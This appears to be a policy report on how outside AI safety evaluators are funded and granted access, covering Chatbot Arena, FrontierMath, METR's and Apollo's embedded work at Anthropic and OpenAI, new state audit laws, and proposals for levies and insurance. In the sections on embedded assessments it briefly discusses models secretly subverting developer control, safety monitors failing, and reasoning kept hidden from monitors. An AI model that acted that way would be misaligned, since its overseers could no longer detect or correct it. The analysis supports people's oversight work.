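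Free-riding has evidently not stopped people from voting on Arena. The Next Web reported more than 10 million votes, though anyone can read the rankings without casting one. Voting takes little time, and Arena avoids the problem by letting voters use the models for free. Avoiding it would be harder for an evaluation that needs months of expert work. Developers also gain from the votes, since Arena shares data from private tests with them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models together received less than a third.

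Their data end in April 2025, five months before Arena began selling evaluations, so developers' fees for that service can't explain the private testing in those data. Arena may have allowed it because a site that ranks the best-known models needs their developers' cooperation. Researchers could study whether the fees have since affected the ratings, as Jiang and colleagues studied S&P, by comparing the ratings of paying and non-paying developers before and after September 2025. They would need Arena's list of customers and the scores of the versions that developers chose not to publish.

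## Case reports from AI evaluators and benchmark makers

Singh and colleagues could study private testing on Chatbot Arena because they had records of millions of votes. Pressure on evaluators usually leaves less evidence, since it happens in contract talks, private conversations and decisions about access. Outsiders know about it mostly from individual cases that became public, often because somebody complained.

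Public complaints can show that developers pressure evaluators and how they do it, but not how often. Suppose developers pressure evaluators in 10 of 40 projects, and the evaluators complain publicly in three and quietly give way in seven. An outsider would see three disputes, the same number as if developers had applied pressure in only three projects and every evaluator had complained.

The cases provide even less evidence about evaluations that never happened. Disputes arise over actual projects, and an evaluator who decides not to propose a test, because it costs too much or because someone else's findings seem good enough, usually leaves no record of the decision. The cases are therefore better evidence about how money and access affect findings than about free-riding.

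### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its hundreds of original problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2 percent. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

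In January 2025 Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for a held-out set of 50 problems, for which it would receive only the questions.

Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong that Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was providing money, but not which one. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

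The late disclosure denied any mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI the chance to do so. It also misled readers of the o3 score, who had reason to assume that OpenAI knew the problems no better than its competitors did. A developer that keeps its promise not to train on a benchmark can still use it to choose between versions of a model, which raises the score in the same way as private testing on Chatbot Arena. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was genuine, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch was still preparing the held-out set.

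A held-out set of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. Suppose a model would solve 25 percent of the problems without having seen any of them. Luck will typically shift its score by about 6 points on the 50 held-out problems and about 3 points on the other 250. The two scores have to differ by about 13 points before luck is an unlikely explanation. Comparing them would therefore expose a developer whose model had memorised the solutions, but not one that had gained 5 points by tuning its model on similar problems.

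In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and the model solved about 10 percent of the problems. OpenAI's money didn't stop Epoch from publishing this unflattering result, although by then Epoch was under a good deal of public scrutiny. The result doesn't prove that OpenAI's earlier score was false, because OpenAI had used more computing power, a different selection of problems and a different version of the model.

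Besiroglu promised that Epoch would be clearer with contributors in future about who was paying and who could access their work. When Epoch added a harder set of 50 problems in July 2025, again with OpenAI's support, it withheld 20 of them from the company.

FrontierMath also shows how a developer can end up paying for a public good. OpenAI had a reason to pay that readers of the free scores lacked, because it received the problems themselves. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private benefit like this raises the funder's share of a benchmark's value, so more good benchmarks get made. But OpenAI's access to the problems also made its own score harder to trust.

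### METR's rules on money and its competition for staff

METR takes no money from AI companies. Donors committed about $71 million to it in 2026. It lists foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine gifts from many donors. With so many sources, no single donor can easily threaten its work, though a few large gifts could still make up much of the total.

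METR also refuses donations that employees of the leading AI developers make or direct. An undated fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with donors to AI safety, described a looser rule. METR was open to gifts from employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, METR could have received 40 percent of its income from employees of one developer, many of whom would presumably own shares in the company it was assessing. If the appeal came before the current rule, METR has since tightened its policy considerably.

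Developers' spending affects even evaluators that refuse their money. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has explained that METR has to compete with developers for staff. Part of its job is to judge developers' arguments that their models are safe, and these arguments depend more and more on the details of how they trained the models. Developers also want to hire the people who can follow such arguments. The fundraising appeal described hiring as the main limit on METR's work, and fundraising as a limit on hiring because AI companies were raising pay so fast.

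Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $2 million a year. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year, the gift pays for five researchers. If developers' job offers push that cost up to $1 million, it pays for only two. Developers can therefore reduce the amount of outside evaluation without meaning to, and a count of donations would not show the reduction.

METR still needs developers to give it access. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its early work with OpenAI, Anthropic and others was a series of informal pilots. The companies gave it computing credits and some non-public access, but METR had no formal arrangements or access commitments.

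### Anthropic's three levels of access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. It told employees that they could share information with the researchers as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The access did not cover customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture (the design of the network), according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

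METR was the first evaluator at the highest of three levels Anthropic has set up. The terms below come from Infobae and a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
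| Middle | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may criticise publicly | – |
| Highest | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Similar to the middle level | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information, but only in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. For example, if METR found that a safety monitor fails because of some feature of a model's architecture, Anthropic could require it to remove the description of that feature. METR could still publish the conclusion that the monitor fails and say that the missing passage was important, but readers couldn't check the reasoning.

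A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that disputes over redactions arise because information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a model's architecture partly determines how much of its reasoning happens in internal calculations instead of written text, and a model that writes out less of its reasoning is harder to monitor.

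METR won its rights through bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. The day before the announcement, METR published a proposal that developers should let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Press coverage, METR's public proposal and the shortage of organisations able to do the job may all have helped it get better terms. A smaller evaluator would have less of these advantages in negotiations.

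SecureBio's terms are much weaker, because it needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, having published a pilot review of the previous one. According to Infobae, Anthropic itself says that an outside evaluator of the most advanced models needs expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio doesn't have the last of these. There may be a good reason, since a careless report on biological weapons could help somebody make one. But Anthropic has also said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio could miss out on these if the company dislikes the result.

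Anthropic compared its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily work better than its legal position, because a bank's examiners work for a public authority that the bank cannot replace, whereas Anthropic chose METR and agreed to its presence. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that developers could choose their own reviewers.

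### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

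Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI dismissed him because he had been warning for months that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

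Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him during his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, and he denied sharing any. Wang warned employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups that they could be next.

OpenAI has rejected this account. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. They said that "these decisions were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They added that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers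 already worked productively with such organisations.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI hasn't published the evidence from its investigation. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. All sides therefore seem to agree that contact with outsiders played a part, but disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason.

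In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three dismissed researchers asked the company to keep its promise to embed evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its own researchers and outsiders. They also asked it to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, but accepted that there could be legal and ethical reasons for not fully explaining the dismissals.

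The dismissals could reduce what evaluators learn even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. An employee who isn't sure which conversations the rules allow will probably have fewer of them, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. A clear written policy would help both honest employees and the company, but a very restrictive one could limit these conversations as much as fear does.

### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

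OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It linked them to its commitments under the White House document on outside assessment. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a stronger promise of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators.

The four organisations differ in their tasks and in their relationships with OpenAI. The table draws on ITPro, OpenAI's announcement as quoted by Mowshowitz, and Transluce's description of its own access.

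| Evaluator | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed; a second study of monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
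| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Access below employee level, according to Transluce |
| Goodfire | Analysis of the inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.)

OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment to all its outside assessors, but METR's rules allow it to accept only access and free model use. Apollo Research is a company, so it can charge fees. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes it as hired by OpenAI, and OpenAI has promised it the tools and computing for its tests.

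Goodfire's position is the most commercial. Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish some of them. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing such an offer suggests that its owners value their independence, but a company that might later be sold has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer, whatever its contract says about payment.

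Apollo's terms are the best documented. Its staff will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

This brief is narrower than some of OpenAI's earlier outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* described independent laboratory work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to questions about a particular risk. Testing fixed claims lets everybody know in advance what would count as a failure, but it leaves out any problem that nobody thought to put on the list.

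OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data just because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also selects the employees who may speak to Apollo about confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI has to be involved before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reported. These rules tell employees what is allowed, which the dismissed researchers had asked for, but they also let the company know who is talking to Apollo.

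Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't tell readers about the monitor. The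 rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes access to records more important, because without them Apollo can't publish even a true story unless OpenAI confirms it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the pilot. This right matters most when a report is inconclusive, because readers can then tell an evaluator that searched thoroughly and found nothing from one that couldn't search.

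### Apollo's public dispute with OpenAI

Before signing on to the OpenAI pilot, Apollo Research set out its own standard in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September. It argued that testing a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also argued that some of the worst risks come from models a company is already using internally, and that many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo concluded that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said from the beginning that the pilot's terms fell short of what it considered a credible embedded evaluation.

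In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators the access it had promised. He said OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access the company initially planned to give. According to Chen, evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and Apollo could ask for more. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Infobae reported the exchange, relying on TechCrunch's reporting.

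The two statements are largely compatible. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date is an enormous amount of material, though it is one part of one model's training. It might be enough for Apollo's claim about training incentives, at least for that model, but it would provide much less evidence about how models behaved while OpenAI's staff were using them.

Testing the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use depends especially on access, because one example would refute the claim but no search can fully prove it. Suppose a model misbehaves in one session in 10,000. If Apollo can read 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts, it has about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one case. If it can read only 1,000, the chance is about 10 percent, and finding nothing would be very weak evidence for the claim. Researchers at Nightingale, the safety group whose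 founder had criticised the agreements in November, predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

Neither company has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI didn't say which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. So it is unclear whether Apollo asked for particular records and failed to get them, or objected to the scope before making detailed requests. Apollo could settle most of the argument by listing its requests in its reports, with the date and outcome of each, if the confidentiality terms allow it.

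The dispute shows that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticise it while the work is under way. Apollo's right to discuss the work's limits probably made this easier. But Meinke was criticising the terms of the evaluation, and nobody yet knows how OpenAI would respond if an evaluator published a damaging finding about a model. Chen's reply also suggests that complaining may put access at risk, since Apollo was still negotiating for wider access with the people it had criticised. METR, Goodfire and Transluce either didn't respond to TechCrunch or declined to comment. Their silence could mean that they were satisfied, bound by confidentiality or unwilling to risk their own access.

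### The AEF-1 standard and Joe Bak-Coleman's criticisms

OpenAI told NPR in November that there were no standards for embedded evaluations. A more general standard for outside evaluation, AEF-1, does exist. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, and it covers how evaluators may be paid, what access they need, and when people with a conflict of interest should take no part in an evaluation.

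These rules deal with the pressures that are easiest to identify. A ban on payment that depends on the result works like the payment rule Bolton and colleagues recommended for credit ratings. A minimum level of access guards against an evaluator putting its name on a test that couldn't have found anything. Recusal removes people whose interests are known.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised the standard, pointing to pressures that are harder to regulate. Evaluators' donors may have stakes in AI companies, and developers can offer evaluators jobs or use the prospect of future access as leverage. The other cases give some idea of how serious each pressure is.

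Some of METR's funding is linked to people who may have stakes in the companies it evaluates. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and it has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt took part in it. If they still own shares, a finding that badly damaged Anthropic could cost them money. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees doesn't cover investors.

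That doesn't show that donors have influenced any of METR's findings. Tallinn has worried publicly about the dangers of AI for many years, and he may want to hear bad news even about a company he has invested in. METR also has many other funders. Comparing its reports on Anthropic with its reports on OpenAI wouldn't show whether donors had influenced them, because the two companies have had different incidents and given METR different access. It would be more practical for evaluators to publish their large donors' known investments in developers, as they already disclose free model use.

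Investors can have the same conflict. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Any bias would probably make Goodfire's findings about OpenAI harsher, if Anthropic had any say in them.

A recusal rule can cover a job offer that an evaluator declares, but not one that a researcher only hopes for. Developers want to hire the same people as METR, and embedded researchers work for months alongside possible future colleagues. Banning evaluators from joining developers for a year or two afterwards would weaken the temptation to favor a future employer. It would also make evaluators' jobs less attractive, and METR already describes hiring as its main constraint. If the researcher in the earlier example wanted extra pay to accept such a ban, that would use up still more of the donor's $2 million.

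Future access is the hardest to deal with, because a standard for evaluators doesn't oblige developers to give anyone access. SecureBio is waiting to hear whether it will get wider rights, and Apollo is negotiating for more access. Evaluators could try to protect themselves by refusing any project whose terms fall below an agreed minimum. If all of them did, developers that wanted a credible outside report would have to offer better terms.

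Evaluators could jointly refuse a developer's terms to get better ones, but a joint refusal is itself a public good. Better terms would benefit every evaluator, including those that did nothing to obtain them, while an evaluator that refuses alone loses the project and whatever it might have learned. It also gains little by refusing as long as another capable evaluator will accept the terms. Apollo accepted a pilot that it said fell short of its standard, and Transluce accepted access that it said was below employee level. Both had reasonable grounds, since partial access can still reveal something important.

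## Laws and funding proposals compared with the evidence

A law can set minimum terms for evaluators, who find it hard to win those terms by refusing projects one at a time. Illinois and California passed such laws in 2026. Other proposals would change the source of funding to insurance, government institutes, grants or a levy on developers. Some of these would increase the amount of evaluation, some would make it more trustworthy, and a few might do both. Hardly anyone has tried them on AI, so most of the evidence comes from the models and older markets already described.

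### Developers choose and pay, under conflict rules

Illinois was the first American state to make large AI developers commission outside audits, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only very large training runs reach. From 2028, they must hire an auditor every year.

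The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but can't make the payment or its size depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to everything it reasonably needs, though the developer can forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

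These rules address two of the problems in the models of credit ratings. The developer can't withhold the fee after a bad report, and it can't hide a finished report and hire another auditor. The rules do less about the auditor's interest in repeat business. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep the client for five years. The ban on conditional payment protects the first $2 million, but the developer can still decide whether the auditor earns the other $8 million. A fixed five-year appointment would protect all $10 million, although it would also make a bad auditor hard to replace.

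The ban on financial interests clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a large consulting contract. Consulting was the problem in the best-known failure of this kind. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An auditor that earned $2 million from a developer for an audit and $20 million for other work would have far more to lose than the audit fee.

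The Illinois law will lead to more audits, but it may not lead to more testing. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it and met the law's other requirements. The framework has to describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside testing. An auditor could therefore find a developer fully compliant without testing any model. The law is also limited to catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in one incident. It does not cover subjects such as the working conditions of data labellers, on which Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations.

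The penalties may be too small to have much effect. An earlier text from the Illinois General Assembly capped the fine for failing to have an audit at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A thorough audit could cost more than the fine, though a developer that openly broke the law would also damage its reputation.

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", evaluators that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. AB 1405, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling audits that check an AI system's compliance with California law.

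| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year, if it is large enough | No | No |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The law leaves the choice open | The law leaves the choice open |
| May the developer pay? | Yes, if pay doesn't depend on the result | Yes, at reasonable market rates and on the same condition | Yes, reasonable pay is not a conflict in itself |
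| Who sees the results? | The public and state officials, with redactions | No rule on publishing individual assessments | The audited company |
| Start | Audits from 2028 | State criteria due by 2028 | Registration from 2029 |

AB 1405 has the most detailed conflict rules. Auditors can't review their own earlier work for the company or assign anyone to the audit who worked on the same subject for the company in the previous 12 months. Nobody may seek a job there while taking part in the audit. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from accepting a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final law has no such ban, so auditors can apply once the audit ends.

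AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to list what the auditor couldn't assess and any important gaps in its access. Apollo Research negotiated the right to make similar statements about its work at OpenAI, and it can publish them. AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give its report to the company, which already knows what access it withheld.

Similar rules failed in Gujarat's old system, where auditors still filed false readings. Bond ratings suggest the bias was milder where agencies had reputations to protect and many clients. Illinois improves on Gujarat's old rules by making reports public, but none of the three American laws requires the state to repeat a fixed share of audits, as the colleges did in the Gujarat experiment. California can investigate a registered auditor after a complaint, but a complaint is unlikely if the auditor and the company are both happy with a careless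 report. Vigilant incentives would have the same problem, because they depend on somebody discovering what the auditor missed.

### Rules in Europe, Congress and the White House

A developer that signs and follows the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on sale, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. When the paper came out in January 2026, many developers had signed the code, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

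The exception for developers that can't find an assessor is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant developer little reason to search hard. The exception will also become harder to use as the supply of evaluators grows, so a grant to train 100 more of them could increase the amount of evaluation without any change to the code.

In July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no progress beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that spending on AI research and development would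 determine which developers the bill covers. If the bill passed with audit requirements at least as strict as those of Illinois, the Illinois agency could accept compliance with the federal law instead, so developers would not pay for the same audit twice.

The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and the companies signed it before anyone had settled how to fund the evaluators. It may have led to some evaluation, since OpenAI linked its November agreements to it, but OpenAI might have signed those anyway. A voluntary pledge also can't stop a company from ending an evaluation arrangement after a damaging report.

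### A levy paid into a common fund

In an appendix, *Frontier AI Auditing* lists alternatives to payment by the audited company: insurers, funds run by regulators, business customers, industry-wide levies, and combinations of these. The paper recommends none of them and calls for research because there is little evidence of how they work, but suggests that "even a small levy" could support a substantial expansion of AI auditing.

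Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund into which the leading developers would each pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Philanthropists could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run it with advice from companies and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators and move them to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference.

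Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each top company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The table applies the same rate to other amounts. The last three rows use invented companies or combinations of companies.

| What the levy applies to | Yearly yield at 0.05 percent |
|---|---|
| Capital spending of $19 billion | $9.5 million |
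| Capital spending of $100 billion | $50 million |
| Five companies with average capital spending of $60 billion | $150 million |
| Revenue of $500 million, the threshold in Illinois | $0.25 million |
| Revenue of $20 billion | $10 million |

The $150 million levy could more than double spending on safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that probably only a few hundred people do this work. If there are 300, each costing $400,000 a year, the field spends about $120 million. The levy would raise 11 times the contributions that METR received in 2024, and more than the £66 million annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Even if the field lost half its present funding, evaluators would have $210 million.

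The estimate is rough. Koivula and Tlaie's range seems to include all the companies' capital spending, some of which has little to do with AI. If only half of that spending counted, the five companies would pay $75 million. But the figures are from 2025, and the largest companies' spending on data centres has grown since then.

The choice of what to tax also affects who pays. A levy on capital spending would charge cloud companies that own data centres but largely miss developers that rent computing from them. A levy on revenue would collect little from a developer with dangerous unreleased models and few customers. A levy on AI research and development spending, which the FRONTIER Act would use to decide whom to regulate, would avoid both problems, but companies would have some freedom to decide what counts as research. Raising $150 million from five developers with revenue of $20 billion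 each would require a levy of 0.15 percent of revenue.

A voluntary fund faces the free-riding problem it is supposed to solve. Suppose every $1 million the fund spends is worth $400,000 to each of five developers because it helps them avoid incidents. A developer that pays in $10 million gets back only $4 million of value from its own contribution, so it prefers to let the others pay. If a compulsory levy made all five pay $10 million, each would get back $20 million, leaving them all better off than if nobody paid.

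The fund Koivula and Tlaie propose depends on companies agreeing to contribute, and a company that disliked a report could threaten to stop paying. With five equal contributors, one departure would cost the fund a fifth of its income. A compulsory levy avoids both problems. It should also increase total funding more reliably than moving money among existing donors, because most of the payers would be developers, who don't currently fund the evaluators that refuse their money. Developers might still cut what they pay other evaluators directly.

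METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would have to decide whether levy money counts as company money. A levy is more like a tax than a gift, because the law requires the payment, a separate body distributes it, and the developer couldn't withdraw it. If METR still refused the money, the fund could pay other evaluators and METR could rely on its donors.

The case that these proposals would improve the quality of evaluations rests mostly on the Gujarat experiment. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would similarly stop companies from choosing and paying their evaluators, and they also recommend that a second person check each evaluation. But that person might be a colleague of the first evaluator, whereas the colleges that did the checking in Gujarat were independent. Rotation may matter less than it seems, since Gujarat's old system already had it.

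Developers could also capture the fund collectively. If they dominate its board, evaluators who go easy on all developers will get more work. A single developer would find it harder to buy a good report, but the industry could agree on undemanding tests. Assigning work at random among qualified evaluators would reduce this risk because the board couldn't steer work towards its favourites, though it would still decide who qualified.

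Funding alone doesn't give evaluators a right to enter a developer's offices or read its records. Illinois gives auditors a right of access but lets developers choose them. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would choose the evaluators, but it would be voluntary and so depend on developers' cooperation. A law could combine the two by raising the money through a levy and giving the evaluators the fund chooses a legal right of access. On the evidence from Gujarat, this would be the most promising way to improve both the amount and the quality of evaluation, as long as somebody also repeats some of the tests.

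### Insurers and business customers

An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities wants to know the real risk, because underestimating it would lose the insurer money. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore describes insurers as natural employers of auditors. Two of the paper's many co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, so they may have an interest in this proposal. There is a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations.

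An insurer cares only about losses it has to pay for. Suppose a policy covers up to $500 million, and an AI system has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $50 billion disaster. The insurer expects to lose $10 million a year. An evaluation that halved that chance would be worth $5 million a year to the insurer but $500 million to the world. The insurer would pay for far less evaluation than society needs, though it would have good reason to want an honest result from any evaluation it bought.

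Boilers also exploded often enough for an insurer to learn from its claims. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks may be global and affect many systems at once, which makes them harder to insure. An insurer that expected a single disaster to bankrupt it would gain little from measuring how severe that disaster could be. Koivula and Tlaie argue that insurance would need the support of strong liability laws, because a developer that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little reason to buy cover.

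Insurers might also keep their findings to themselves. An insurer that knows that a developer is riskier than it looks can charge the right price, and publishing that finding would help its competitors do the same. Funding from insurers could therefore improve the quality of evaluation without giving the public or other evaluators much they could use. A government could require publication, but insurers would then be tempted to wait for one another's results.

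Business customers could also pay for evaluations, especially in regulated fields such as medicine and banking. But one hospital could share its report with another that hadn't paid, which is also the problem with charging investors for bond ratings. A government that buys AI systems can avoid this problem by making an audit a condition of purchase, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. It can then publish the results because it doesn't need to sell them. This would lead to more evaluation of the products the government buys, but not of models that developers use only internally.

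### Government institutes and free-riding between countries

Government institutes don't need developers' fees or donors, and they have no reason to sell their findings. An international network formed in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It became the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

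Britain's institute is by far the best documented. It had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, or about £1 per person in the country, when *Frontier AI Auditing* came out. The American centre had substantially fewer resources. The British institute also published a relatively large, though still limited, amount about its methods and findings, while other governments rarely published reports on their evaluations.

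Each government has a reason to leave evaluation to others, because a published finding about a model is useful wherever the model is sold. Britain produces about 3 percent of the world's economic output. If its government counted only the benefit to Britain, and that benefit were proportional to output, it would stop spending when another pound would still bring the world about £33 in benefits. Other governments making the same calculation would also stop too early, and those with the smallest economies would stop earliest.

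In the effort model, when one participant values findings more than the others do, that participant does all the work. The British institute's prominence looks a little like this, but other explanations are just as plausible. Smaller countries may lack computing or staff, as Kenya's role in the network's joint tests suggests. Britain may also get benefits it doesn't share, such as early access to models, advice for its own ministries and some influence over international rules. Showing free-riding would require evidence that other governments planned more evaluation and cut it back because they could read Britain's findings.

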